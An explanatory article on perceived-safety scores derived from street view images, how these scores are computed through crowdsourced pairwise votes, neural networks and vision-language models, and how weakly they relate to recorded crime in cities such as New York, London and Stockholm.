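# Perceived-safety scores from street images in crime prediction, and their biases

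## What is a perceived-safety score, and why would it help predict crime?

A perceived-safety score is a number that estimates how safe a place looks to people who see a picture of it. A computer vision model calculates it from street view imagery, the eye-level photographs that companies such as Google take, mostly from vehicles, and tie to map coordinates. Researchers have compared these scores with police records for more than a decade, and some now use them in models that forecast where in a city crime will happen.

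For example, in *Cities Are Physical Too*, Naik, Raskar and Hidalgo (2016) show a Google Street View image that their algorithm, Streetscore, rated 5.2 out of 10. Other images in the figure scored 1.58, 4.61, 5.44 and 8.48. High-scoring images typically show houses or townhouses on tree-lined streets, while low-scoring ones show parking lots, empty streets and industrial buildings. The average census tract (a neighbourhood-sized statistical area) across the 19 American cities they studied scored 5.6, so a street rated 5.2 looks slightly less safe than average.

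Streetscore came out of a collaboration at the MIT Media Lab. For *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) showed people random pairs of street images online and asked "Which place looks safer?", and the algorithm learned to predict the votes. The 5.2 is therefore a prediction that this image would win a middling share of votes against other street images. It uses no data on robberies or burglaries. *Do Streetscapes Still Matter for Customer Ratings of Eating and Drinking Establishments* (2025), a study of restaurants in Washington, DC, used a model trained on a later and larger set of votes, and advises treating such scores as approximations of perception.

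The word "safe" in the question was also ambiguous. Streetsblog USA's *What Can an Algorithm Tell Us About How People Perceive Streets* (2014) noted that the survey did not separate violent crime from traffic danger, and that Queens Boulevard in New York, which had many traffic injuries and deaths, rated poorly. In *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave their raters in Chengdu a list of danger signs that included missing traffic lights and badly protected construction sites. They also asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model (a general model that takes images and text and answers in text), to compare two streets and explain its choice. It credited one street with clear paths, trees, traffic signals and flowering plants, marked the other down for debris and unmanaged construction, and did not mention crime.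 A low score can therefore reflect fear of traffic as well as fear of crime.

### Four things that go by the name of safety

A perceived-safety score estimates how safe a street looks to someone viewing a picture of it. It does not measure how safe residents feel, how much crime the police record, or how much crime actually happens.

A viewer judging a street from a picture has little information. Salesses and colleagues note that a photograph has no sound or smell, and that weather and time of day can change the impression. Detroitography's *Map* (2014), a blog post, describes two places in Detroit where a local blogger disagreed with Streetscore. A vacant house on the Eastside got a high score, perhaps because of the greenery around it, while St. John's Church, with its mown grass, got a low one. The blogger knew that there are always cars outside the church, which a rater in another country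 would not know from a single image. Two pictures that one blogger picked prove little about Streetscore's accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues describe perceived safety as a passing response to the immediate surroundings, and fear of crime as a more lasting feeling that people carry from place to place. Surveys usually measure fear of crime. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) uses a Gallup question about whether there is any area within a mile of home where the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. In 2024, 35% of Americans said yes, the same share as in 1968.

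Police crime data depend on what victims report and where officers look. Lopez and Graham note that, apart from homicide, people typically report fewer than seven in ten of most kinds of violent crime. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a walking-route planner for Manchester and Huddersfield in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, warn that police data underrepresent the offences most relevant to violence against women and girls. They also warn that a planner using only those data treats a street with no reported offences as safe, whatever it is like to walk down.

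Ideally, a perceived-safety score would be tested against the crime that actually happens, but no one has that data street by street. The closest measure is a victim survey, which records what happened to a sample of people, whether or not they told the police. By that measure, violent victimisation in the United States fell from 79.8 per 1,000 people in the 1990s to 23.3 in 2024, while the share of people afraid to walk alone at night fell only from 43% to 35%. But a national sample is too small to measure crime on a single block. In practice, street-level predictions have to be tested against recorded crime, so any differences in reporting between neighbourhoods affect the results.

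### Why anyone expects a link

Criminologists have several reasons to think that how a street looks is related to how much crime occurs there. *Crime and Visually Perceived Safety of the Built Environment* (Abraham, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two in Stockholm, reviews most of these reasons.

The best-known explanation is the broken windows theory, which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling set out in 1982. They argued that visible disorder, such as litter, graffiti or a smashed window, suggests that nobody is in control. This invites more serious offences, and the resulting crime and fear produce more disorder. If they are right, a street photograph shows one of the causes of crime. *Do People Shape Cities, or Do Cities Shape People?* (Naik, Kominers and colleagues, 2015) points out that the name now also covers a separate claim about policing, that cracking down on minor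 offences deters larger ones. New York City used the theory to justify strict enforcement against public drinking and turnstile jumping, but image scores can't show whether such enforcement works.

Researchers still disagree over whether disorder causes crime. Salesses and colleagues describe experiments by Kees Keizer's group in which people were more likely to litter or steal when there was graffiti nearby or when shopping carts had been abandoned in a parking garage. The usual objection is that something else, such as a liquor store, may produce both disorder and crime. In their review, Abraham and colleagues cite researchers who, as recently as 2024, have questioned the link, doubted that disorder and crime are distinct, and asked whether physical disorder (broken street lights) works in the same way as social disorder (open drug use). The doubt about whether disorder and crime are distinct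 is a problem for image scores because graffiti is often vandalism, so a correlation between graffiti and recorded vandalism is partly a correlation between a crime and itself. The experiments also concern petty rule-breaking rather than serious crimes such as robbery.

Litter in a street image could help predict assaults even if it doesn't cause them, for example because a liquor store leads to both. But a model that already has the locations of liquor stores would then gain little from the image, and cleaning up the litter would not stop the assaults.

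Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, does not rely on disorder to explain crime. A crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet and no capable guardian is around. *CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with a language model that makes the offenders' decisions. An offender's motivation depends on its profile and its earlier successes and failures. A target's vulnerability depends on who the target is and on the surroundings. Guardianship depends on how close the police are and on a perceived-safety score for the area. Using the score this way assumes that somebody is watching a street that looks safe, which seems reasonable but is a fairly strong assumption.

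Oscar Newman's 1972 idea of defensible space holds that the height of a block and the position of its windows affect whether residents can see the ground outside and whether they treat it as theirs to look after. The idea became part of the framework for Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design, an approach to planning that tries to design out opportunities for offending. Photographs show many of the relevant features, such as walls and sightlines, and people's fear seems to respond to the same features. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Bonnie Fisher and Jack Nasar, in which the places people saw as most unsafe were those where they could not see far and an offender had plenty of cover. A good view and a place to hide are also useful to offenders.

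Jane Jacobs argued in 1961 that varied uses and a good street layout bring people out, and that their "eyes on the street" provide informal surveillance. Her idea fits image scores imperfectly, because the images usually show hardly anyone. In their 19-city study, Naik and colleagues attribute this to Google often photographing streets early in the morning. Their scores still rise with population density, which they explain by the architecture of dense places. At best, then, the model identifies the kind of street where people tend to be around to watch.

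Sometimes we can see which of these ideas a score is closest to. In Parkinson and colleagues' method, a vision-language model captions each image, and a classifier then rates the risk from the caption alone. It rated one Huddersfield image as high risk, with a confidence of 0.71. The caption mentioned graffiti, but the topic containing graffiti had a weight of only 0.09, against 0.88 for a topic with words such as "city", "empty" and "walking". The rating was therefore based mainly on emptiness, which is closer to Jacobs's idea than to broken windows. The researchers chose this image by hand as a readable example, so it may not be typical.

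### Why a safe-looking street can still have a lot of crime

Even if all these theories are right, a place that looks safe can still have a lot of crime. Shopfronts, restaurants and passers-by make a busy centre feel safe, but the crowds also give thieves many wallets and phones to steal. In Stockholm, Abraham and colleagues found that large parts of the inner city both look safe and have high recorded crime. In central London, the model in *An interpretable machine learning framework for measuring urban perceptions* gives good safety scores to most of Westminster and the City of London.

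Routine activity theory itself offers an explanation for this, since a place that draws crowds brings offenders and targets together. More people may mean more opportunities for theft, until there are enough onlookers to deter offenders. Parks can also have opposing effects, because they can bring neighbours together and give offenders somewhere to hide. A single score per street cannot separate these effects, and there is no reason to think that the crowd size at which onlookers begin to deter offenders is the same for pickpocketing and assault.

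The Stockholm images show streets in daylight, so a street of bars may look pleasant in them even if it is less safe at night. The images also cover only places close to roads that cars can use.

Conversely, the model rates parts of northern Stockholm as looking unsafe, but they have clusters of low recorded street theft and vandalism. There may really be little crime there, or residents who trust the police less may not report it. Both this case and the reverse, a safe-looking place with much recorded crime, are mismatches. Some papers call a mismatch "perception bias", a slightly unfortunate name because the error could equally be in the police data.

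### Predicting crime by place

Place-based crime prediction means forecasting how much recorded crime each small area of a city will have over a given period, such as the next week or year. The areas may be grid squares or census units. For each area, the model typically uses past crime, census data on income and population, and land use, and some studies add a perceived-safety score. The model outputs either an expected number of crimes for each area or a ranking of the areas.

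Much of the interest is in hotspots, the small areas that together hold a large share of a city's recorded crime. Zeng and colleagues count the crimes *c(g)* in each area *g* over the time window and sort the areas from most to least. They define hotspots as the top α% of areas that together account for β% of all crimes, typically with α = 20 and β = 50. Chicago roughly fits these values, with about half its crime in 20% of its census block groups. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 areas and 10,000 crimes, these values would give 200 hotspots averaging 25 crimes each, while the other 800 areas would average 6.25.

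If crime hotspots stay in the same places from year to year, last year's crime map is already a decent forecast. An image score is then worth having only if adding it to the existing inputs improves the forecast.

Person-based prediction estimates whether a particular individual will offend, using facts about that individual such as previous arrests. Perceived-safety scores are used in place-based prediction, which has no named person in its inputs or output. *CrimeMind* does simulate individual offenders, but all 1,000 are invented, and their crimes are added up by area before being compared with police data. Place-based forecasts still affect the people who live in an area if the city sends more officers there because of them.

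### Why use pictures at all

The main advantage of perceived-safety scores is coverage. Gallup's poll reaches at least 1,000 American adults a year, which is enough to track national opinion but not to compare two streets. Sending trained observers out gives finer detail but takes a lot of time and money. Naik and colleagues estimate that Manhattan has roughly 72,000 blocks and that rating one image per street segment across all of New York would take about a million evaluations.

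A model can score far more images than people could rate. In Stockholm, 2,371 residents each compared ten pairs of images drawn from a sample of about 5,000, and a model trained on their answers could then score about a million images of the city. Parkinson and colleagues classified 654,115 images across 36 electoral wards. Models can also score old photographs. Naik and colleagues compared images of the same streets from 2007 and 2014 to measure how neighbourhoods had changed, which can't be done retrospectively with a survey. A model can also score a street where nobody has ever reported a crime.

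A perceived-safety score can help predict where crime will happen but hardly when, because the input stays the same until someone takes a new photograph. Without a new one, forecasts for June and December would both use the same photograph from May.

Scores and recorded crime might also match because both partly reflect a neighbourhood's reputation. Salesses and colleagues found that images people judged safer were mostly also those they judged more upper-class, with one rating accounting for 69% of the variation in the other. Abraham and colleagues suggest that Stockholm residents may recognise the style of the city's large housing estates and react to what they associate with it. If votes partly follow a neighbourhood's standing, and police attention does too, scores and recorded crime will agree to some extent even where the street is no more dangerous than others.

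## How does a model turn a street photograph into a safety score?

Researchers produce most perceived-safety scores in the same way. They take a sample of street images and ask people which of two images looks safer. They turn the votes into a score for each image and train a model to predict those scores from the images. The model then scores every available image of a city, and the researchers average the results by area. Newer methods replace some of these steps with a vision-language model, but they still need human judgements to check the results. A perception model is any vision model that outputs a perceived-safety score from an image, regardless of the method used to build it.

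### Choosing images and collecting votes

The best-known votes come from Place Pulse, the MIT Media Lab's online survey, which had two versions. For Place Pulse 1.0, Salesses and colleagues used 4,136 images: 1,706 of New York, 1,236 of Boston, 650 of Linz and 544 of Salzburg. The American images came from Google Street View, and the team collected the Austrian ones on site. Voters were not told where the images were taken, and they could mark a pair as equal. The safety question drew 93,622 votes. Two other questions asked which place looked more upper-class and which looked more unique.

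Zhang and colleagues note that people understand rating scales differently, so one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because those two raters can still agree on which of two streets looks safer. But a single vote doesn't record how much safer that street looks, so researchers need many votes to estimate the difference.

To see how many votes are needed, Salesses and colleagues split the votes into two sets, scored the same images from each set and compared the results. They estimate that, with as many safety votes as they had, the scores from one group of voters would account for about 86% of the variation in the scores from another. As a rule of thumb, 22 to 32 votes per image were enough to get above 75%. The votes were also fairly consistent with one another. When image A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C about 87% of the time.

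Place Pulse 2.0 was much larger. Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning the City*, laid a uniform grid over 56 cities in 28 countries and downloaded 110,988 Street View images taken between 2007 and 2012. Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons on six questions, including 370,134 on safety. On average, each image appeared in fewer than eight safety comparisons, too few to score it reliably from its own votes. This affected how the researchers built their model.

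### From votes to a score

The simplest score for an image is the share of its comparisons that it won. This is unfair to an image that happened to meet strong opponents, in the same way that a football team's record depends on its fixtures. Salesses and colleagues therefore correct for the opponents. An image's win ratio *W* is its wins divided by all its comparisons, including ties, and its loss ratio is its losses divided by the same total. The image's Q-score is then

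*Q* = 10/3 × (*W* + *A* − *B* + 1)

where *A* is the average win ratio of the images it beat, and *B* is the average loss ratio of the images that beat it. Beating images that usually win raises the score, and losing to images that usually lose lowers it. Without the 1, the bracket could run from −1 to 2. Adding 1 and multiplying by 10/3 stretches that range to 0 to 10.

Suppose an image won 18 of its 30 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 3, so that *W* = 0.6. The images it beat had an average win ratio of 0.5, and the images that beat it had an average loss ratio of 0.3. Then *Q* = 10/3 × (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1) = 6.0. With the same record against weaker opponents, with the 0.5 and the 0.3 swapped, the image would have scored 4.7.

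An image's score is relative to the other images in the dataset. If researchers added thousands of pleasant suburban streets, a city-centre street would lose more of its comparisons and its score would fall, even though the street had not changed. So a 6.0 in one dataset is not equivalent to a 6.0 in another. New York's images in Place Pulse 1.0 averaged 4.47 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so a 6.0 there would be about one standard deviation above the city's average.

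Many later projects instead use TrueSkill, an algorithm Microsoft developed to rank online game players. It treats each image as a player and each vote as a match. For every image, it keeps an estimate of how safe the place looks and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After each vote, the winner's estimate goes up and the loser's goes down. The change is larger when the result is surprising or the image's estimate is still uncertain. An image with three votes and an image with thirty could have the same estimate, but TrueSkill, unlike the Q-score, would record that the first is much less certain. According to Dubey and colleagues, TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image for a stable ranking. Researchers then usually train a model on the ranked scores alone, which discards the uncertainty.

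### From hand-built features to neural networks

Votes cover only the sampled images, so scoring a whole city takes a model. Streetscore, which produced the 5.2 in the opening example, was the first well-known such model. Naik, Philipoom and colleagues (2014) used it to score about a million images of 21 cities in the US Northeast and Midwest, at 200 images per square mile. They trained it on TrueSkill scores for images of New York and Boston, so its scores are not Q-scores, although both scales run from 0 to 10.

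Streetscore summarises an image as a list of numbers using methods its designers chose, rather than learning what to look for. Naik and colleagues found that three of these methods worked best. One, called GIST, describes the rough layout of the scene. Another counts how often small texture patterns occur, such as those typical of foliage or brick, and the third counts colours. Support vector regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a formula that turns these numbers into a score close to the one from the votes.

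Dubey and colleagues argue that a model trained on two cities can't be accurate where the architecture is different. Their own model is a convolutional neural network, which learns from examples what patterns in an image matter. Because Place Pulse 2.0 had so few votes per image, they trained the network directly on the votes instead of scoring each image first.

During training, two copies of the same network each receive one image of a pair and output a number. If the image that people chose gets the higher number, there is no penalty. Otherwise, the penalty is the square of the difference. For example, if the chosen image gets 5.0 and the other gets 5.5, the penalty is 0.25. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all pairs, along with a second penalty for failing to predict which image people chose when given both. An image with only a few votes can still get a sensible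 score because the network learns from votes on similar streets.

The best network picked the winner in 73.5% of the votes that the researchers had held back for testing. A model with hand-built features like Streetscore's got 56.7% right, and guessing would get 50%. The test left out votes that called a pair equal, which made up 13.2% of the dataset. No model could reach 100%, because people shown the same pair often disagree. The best network got only 64.1% right when it was trained on Place Pulse 1.0 alone, which has fewer and less varied images.

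Dubey and colleagues turned predicted votes into scores by having the network predict the vote for about 30 random pairs per image, then running TrueSkill on the results. One of the network's mistakes was to rate highways lined with forest as very safe, probably because trees usually go with safe-looking streets in the votes, and it had not learned that few people would want to walk along a highway.

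### Models trained on one city

A model trained on 56 cities may not fit any one of them well, so some researchers collect local votes. In *What Makes a Place Safe?*, Ceccato, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the Stockholm residents' votes mentioned earlier, which compared each image with nine others on average. They trained a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, to predict scores from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. They then used it to score images taken roughly every 50 metres across the city, with four views at each location.

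Ceccato and colleagues describe the model's average error as less than one point and its output as highly aligned with human perceptions. Their figure, 0.82, is a mean squared error, so the typical error is its square root, about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. The scores of Stockholm's locations have a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the error on one image seems to be about as large as the usual difference between a place and the city average. This comparison is rough, because each location has several views and the error is for single images, but it suggests that one image's score is weak evidence about one street. Averaging over many images cancels random errors but not errors that the model makes consistently, such as overrating trees.

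Models trained on one city's ratings are also used to score other cities. One model learned from 22,637 ratings that 331 people gave to street images of Amsterdam. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Urban Sensing*, used it to score streets in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila, then treated those scores as the ground truth for training another model. High accuracy for the second model therefore shows that it reproduces the Amsterdam-trained model's scores, not that it captures how people in those cities see their streets.

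### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can rate an image without special training, so the simplest method is to ask it for a number. CrimeMind, the crime simulation described earlier, does this and tunes the prompt's wording to bring the ratings closer to human ones. Zhang and colleagues asked for pairwise comparisons instead and tested how well the answers matched people's.

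The researchers took 1,000 images of Chengdu, and 50 volunteers compared each image with 40 others. An image gained a point if it looked safer, lost a point if it looked more dangerous and got nothing if the rater could not decide. The researchers averaged the totals and rescaled them to run from 0 to 10. They repeated this for Osaka, then had seven models rate the images by the same procedure. Scores from the best model, GPT-4o, explained 40% of the variation in the human scores in Chengdu and 45% in Osaka. The figures were 33% and 36% for its predecessor, GPT-4V, and 13% and 12% for the weakest model, MiniGPT-4.

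These models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4V to GPT-4o suggests that newer ones would do better. But the volunteers and the models were given the same written list of signs of safety and danger. Some of their agreement may come from applying that list, and it might be lower with raters who went by their own feelings.

Comparing pairs is also impractical for a whole city. Zhang and colleagues had four images from each of 69,681 locations in Chengdu, so 40 comparisons per image would have meant about 11 million questions. Instead, they used the 1,000 images with known scores as reference images, or anchors. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, converts each picture into a list of 512 numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. For each new image, the method averages the scores of the most similar anchors, up to ten, giving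 more weight to closer matches.

With only three anchors, for example, the new image might have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to anchors with scores of 7, 6 and 3. It would then score (0.9 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.7 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 5.5. A location's score is the average score of its four views.

In tests on anchor images, this method explained 47% of the variation in Chengdu and 51% in Osaka. A conventional ResNet, fine-tuned for the task, explained 13% and 15%, so the anchors help a lot when human votes are scarce. But GPT-4o, rather than the volunteers, scored the anchors used for the city-wide scores, so any systematic error in its judgements passes to every street that resembles those anchors. Anchors scored by weaker models gave results that agreed less well with people.

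Parkinson and colleagues use a vision-language model only to write the captions described earlier. One program sorts the caption's words into five topics and another measures how positive the wording is. A classifier then uses these six numbers to class the image as low, neutral or high in perceived risk. This lets a resident or council officer read the caption, compare it with the photograph and dispute the result. Using captions need not reduce accuracy much, since the best way of encoding them did about as well in the researchers' benchmark as using CLIP's numbers for the image directly.

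The classifier's weak point is its training data, 49 images with fear-of-crime ratings from what Parkinson and colleagues believe is the largest public dataset of its kind. They applied the classifier to every image they had of Manchester and Huddersfield. They also compared its predictions with the ratings of local people, who gave 3,669 ratings to 494 images from the Huddersfield area over 70 sessions. The correlation between the predicted class and the average rating was 0.26.

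The classifier's correlation is so low partly because people disagree with one another. Two people rating the same image on a five-point scale differed by 1.17 points on average. With about seven ratings per image, the researchers estimate that even a perfect model could not have reached a correlation above about 0.74. The classifier reached roughly a third of that.

They then tried a stronger version. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.84 on the 49 images, compared with 0.58 for the original. But in Huddersfield the correlation between its scores and the ratings was 0.25, no better than before. So a perception model's accuracy on a benchmark may be a poor guide to how well it works on a particular city's streets, at least when the benchmark is small and comes from somewhere else.

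### Which visible features move the score

To find out what a perception model responds to, researchers often run a second model that labels every pixel as tree, road, building and so on. They can then compare each label's share of the pixels with the safety score. Ceccato and colleagues did this for six types of planning area in Stockholm, averaging each share over the images from that type of area.

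| Type of area | Mean score (1–9) | Buildings | Trees | Road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family housing | 5.26 | 11% | 28% | 18% | 22% |
| Inner city | 5.04 | 35% | 13% | 22% | 13% |
| Functionalist apartment areas | 4.97 | 21% | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Suburbs along the metro | 4.88 | 17% | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| Large-scale estates | 4.57 | 14% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Mixed areas with industry, harbours and major roads | 4.37 | 17% | 20% | 23% | 22% |

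Greenery seems to help, since the leafiest areas rank first, but it can't be the whole explanation. The inner city has the fewest trees and ranks second, while the large-scale estates have almost twice the inner city's share of trees and rank fifth.

Ceccato and colleagues conclude that low scores occur mainly in industrial or mixed areas where road fills a high percentage of the image. Their lowest-scoring example images show wide roads and empty space, and they suspect that people were thinking of traffic when they gave such places low scores. The averages only weakly support this conclusion, since road fills 23% of the image in the lowest-scoring areas and 22% in the inner city. The kind of road and what stands beside it probably matter more than how much of the image is road.

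The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. After they allowed for income, recorded crime and other differences, the mixed industrial areas still scored roughly 4 to 7% lower than the inner city. Places with more bars, restaurants and parks scored higher. The basic version of the regression explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores between neighbourhoods.

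The evidence that upkeep affects the score is weaker. GPT-4V gave a street a lower score because of debris, as described earlier, but the prompt had listed garbage and damaged buildings as signs of danger. In Stockholm, the number of graffiti and damage reports had no clear relationship with the score. This doesn't show that graffiti has no effect on the model's scores, because residents submitted the reports through a city app or website, and many of the incidents may not be visible in the images.

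Enclosure, meaning how far buildings and other objects close in the view, appears to raise safety scores in some places and lower them in others. In Chengdu, the streets with the highest scores were mostly in the dense centre, with a lot of enclosure and little greenery. In the Huddersfield example, enclosure and emptiness together produced a high-risk rating. An enclosed street full of shops and an empty enclosed alley may have similar pixel counts but look very different to a pedestrian.

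Using pixel counts also means assuming that a large object matters more than a small one. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems*, tested this in Helsingborg, Sweden. They showed 127 passers-by ten pairs of street images each, from a set of 300, and recorded where each person looked while choosing the safer place. People paid little attention to the sky, although it took up much of the picture. They looked a lot at cars, vans and buses, especially in images that were rarely chosen as safe. In the safer-looking images, they also looked at small things such as stairways, chairs and flags. Where people look is only a clue to why they chose an image, since someone may notice a flag without feeling safer.

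Kang and colleagues then compared people's gaze with heatmaps of the parts of each image that most influenced the Stockholm-trained model's output. They used seven techniques to produce the heatmaps. The best technique scored only 0.016 on a measure of whether people's gaze and the heatmap concentrated on the same objects, where 1 would be a perfect match. In some images, people looked at the texture of a façade while the heatmap highlighted the path. The researchers recommend the two techniques that came closest to matching people's gaze, but the scores are so low that it seems unwise to treat any of these heatmaps as an explanation of why people feel unsafe.

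Much of what a perceived-safety score captures may be how pleasant a street looks in general, rather than anything specific to safety. When Dubey and colleagues generated scores for several qualities, the safety scores shared 83% of their variation with the beauty scores and 80% with the liveliness scores.

### What gets lost between the street and the map

Like the Stockholm images, most street view imagery shows streets in daylight and only near roads that cars can use. A perception model can detect a lamp post in a daytime photograph, but not whether the lamp works.

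Taking street images only from roads for cars leaves large gaps. In the four Southeast Asian cities, Li and colleagues found that the available images directly covered only 13 to 31% of the road network. They filled the gaps by predicting scores from satellite data and other maps. These predictions matched the image-based scores fairly well, but they can't correct any mistakes in those scores. In Manchester, Parkinson and colleagues had no classified image near 14% of the walking network, mostly footpaths. Their route planner gives these paths a medium risk so that it doesn't treat them as safe just because data is missing.

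The gaps can bias the scores of a whole type of neighbourhood. Stockholm's large-scale estates separate pedestrians from traffic, with walkways between the buildings and through greenery. Ceccato and colleagues suspect this kept the camera cars out of parts of the estates, because the images show more sky than expected for places full of high-rise blocks. If so, the estates' low average score partly reflects the roads around them rather than the paths residents use every day.

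Images go out of date too. The Stockholm images were taken between 2010 and 2019, and residents voted on them in 2021. Li and colleagues note that some urban areas get new images every few years and others much less often.

Averaging then hides differences, first between the views at a single location. A place whose four views score 8, 6, 4 and 2 has the same average as a place whose four views all score 5, although only the first has a side that looks dangerous.

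The loss is greater over a large area. In Stockholm, the average scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring area types differ by 0.89 points, about the same as the standard deviation within a single type. The published averages imply that area type accounts for only about 9% of the variation between locations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one location in seven in the lowest-scoring type looks safer than the average location in the highest-scoring type.

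## Do streets that look unsafe have more recorded crime?

Streets that look unsafe have more recorded crime in some cities and less in others, but the relationship is weak. In Stockholm, areas with more recorded crime look slightly less safe than otherwise similar areas. In Inner London and a large district of Beijing, places that look safer have slightly more recorded crime. The studies count different crimes over areas of different sizes, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

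### The first comparisons

In the best-known early test, Salesses and colleagues averaged the Q-scores of the images in each New York zip code and compared the averages with the number of homicides there between 2003 and 2011. The scores came directly from people's votes, not from a model. They wanted to check that the votes held useful information about places, not to show that a street's looks cause homicides.

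Neighbouring zip codes tend to resemble one another, which violates an assumption of ordinary regression. The researchers therefore split each variable into a broad pattern across the city and a local remainder. The local part of a zip code's safety score measures whether the area looks safer or less safe than expected from its surroundings.

Population, area, income and age explained 69.9% of the variation in the logarithm of homicides. Adding ratings of how safe and how upper-class the zip codes looked raised this to 79.4%. The ratings added eight terms, because the researchers split the average and the spread of each rating into broad and local parts. The published test statistics imply a sample of about 110 zip codes, in which eight meaningless terms would add roughly two percentage points by chance. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, but it comes from the safety and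 class ratings together.

The detailed results give less support for using the scores to compare nearby places. In the full model, homicides were more common in the broad parts of the city that looked less safe, with a p-value of 0.003. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none.) But the local safety score, which compares a zip code with its surroundings, had no clear relationship with homicides, with a p-value of 0.64.

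*Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, describes another early study, in which Ordonez and Berg trained models on Place Pulse and a second set of crowdsourced ratings. It reports that the models' predictions correlated highly with official statistics on both crime and wealth. Because the predictions also correlated with wealth, some of their correlation with crime may reflect which neighbourhoods are poor.

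Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Perception bias*, scored census block groups in Houston with an existing perception model and sorted them by the mismatch between score and crime rate. Neighbourhoods with many daytime visitors were more likely to be safer than they looked, while those with many night-time visitors were more likely to be more dangerous.

Later papers describe the average relationship in Houston in opposite ways. Abraham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that safer-looking places have less crime, while *Safe or Unsafe?* (Gu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that they have more. The term "perception bias" is also used more broadly now. *Safer Places*, a University of Texas at Austin project page from a group that works on these scores, uses it for gaps between scores and resident surveys as well as gaps between scores and crime.

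Unexpectedly, areas of Inner London that looked safer had slightly more theft. *An interpretable machine learning framework for measuring urban perceptions* trained a model on Place Pulse 2.0 and used it to score 122,733 panoramas for perceived safety. It averaged the scores by Output Area, the smallest census unit in the UK, and compared them with yearly thefts per resident from 2015 to 2019. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the areas on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was close to zero, at 0.18.

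Theft correlated more strongly with some of the other ratings, at 0.35 for looking wealthy, 0.26 for looking lively and −0.30 for looking boring. This fits the idea that thieves go where there are crowds and money. The researchers also suggest that people avoid places that look unsafe, or are more careful there, which leaves thieves with fewer easy targets. These correlations don't account for land use or income, so they can't show which explanation is right.

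### Areas of Stockholm

The Stockholm study did allow for such differences. Abraham and colleagues used the city-wide scores described earlier, from a model trained on 23,710 comparisons by 2,371 residents. The researchers asked half of the residents which image felt safer and the other half which felt more unsafe, in case the wording affected the answers. They dropped images with fewer than five comparisons before training the model.

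They averaged the scores over 387 small administrative units called "base areas" and compared them with police records of outdoor crime per 1,000 residents. They looked at total crime, and separately at street violence, vandalism and street theft, which here includes robbery as well as pickpocketing. They left out offences such as domestic violence, which mostly happen indoors.

The main analysis was a spatial lag regression, which allows an area's score to depend on the scores of the areas next to it:

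*score* = ρ × *neighbours' scores* + β × *crime rate* + *other factors* + *error*

The other factors were average income, the share of elderly residents, parks, restaurants, commercial land, daytime visitors and the type of planning area. The estimate of ρ was about 0.5, so areas next to safe-looking areas tended to look safe too. The researchers ran the regression once for each measure of crime.

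| Crime measure | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total crime | −0.560 | 0.016 |
| Street violence | −0.516 | 0.044 |
| Street theft | −0.677 | 0.048 |
| Vandalism | −0.531 | 0.037 |

All four coefficients are negative, so areas with more crime tended to look less safe. The size of the difference is unclear because Abraham and colleagues do not give the units of the crime rate in the regression. The units can't be crimes per 1,000 residents, because then an area with 20 more crimes per 1,000 residents than another would score about 11 points lower, which is more than the 0-to-10 range of the Q-score method that the study followed.

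The regression also uses crime to predict the score. The researchers chose this direction because theories such as broken windows imply that places with visible disorder and opportunities for crime will look less safe. Someone forecasting crime needs to estimate it from the score, and can't use the −0.560 to work out how much crime to expect. Each version of the model explains about 49% of the variation in scores, not in crime.

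Crime contributed little to that 49%. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra variable, and a lower value is better. Adding all the variables together lowered the AIC from 680 to about 495. Judging by the published test results, removing the neighbours' scores would raise it by about 64 points, while removing total crime would raise it by only about 4.

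Three of the four p-values are also only just below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The researchers used the same cut-off to choose which land-use variables to keep, and selecting variables this way can make the final p-values too low. However, they report that adding and removing other variables did not substantially change the main findings.

### Where Stockholm's maps disagree

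Abraham and colleagues also mapped clusters of high and low values using the Getis–Ord Gi* statistic, which tests whether an area and its neighbours together differ from the city average by more than chance would explain. The maps of crime and perceived safety agree in some places. For example, Olovslund, an affluent neighbourhood in the west, looks safe and lies in a cluster of low crime.

Perceived safety and recorded crime disagree mainly in the city centre and the north. The city centre has high crime but mostly looks safe, except around the central station. Northern districts such as Husby and Akalla look unsafe, but the poorer northern districts have no clusters of high crime on any of the four measures, and they have clusters of low street theft and vandalism.

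The most convincing explanation for the centre is crowds, which can make a place feel safe but also attract thieves. Restaurants are densest there, and areas with more restaurants had higher safety scores in the regression. But the number of daytime visitors had no clear relationship with the score (p = 0.27), so the look of a restaurant street may make it seem safe, rather than how many people visit the area.

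In the north, the clusters of low recorded crime are for theft and vandalism only, so under-reporting could explain them if people there still reported violence fairly reliably. But an area with fewer shops and visitors would also have fewer thefts. Police records cannot distinguish between these explanations, though a victim survey could.

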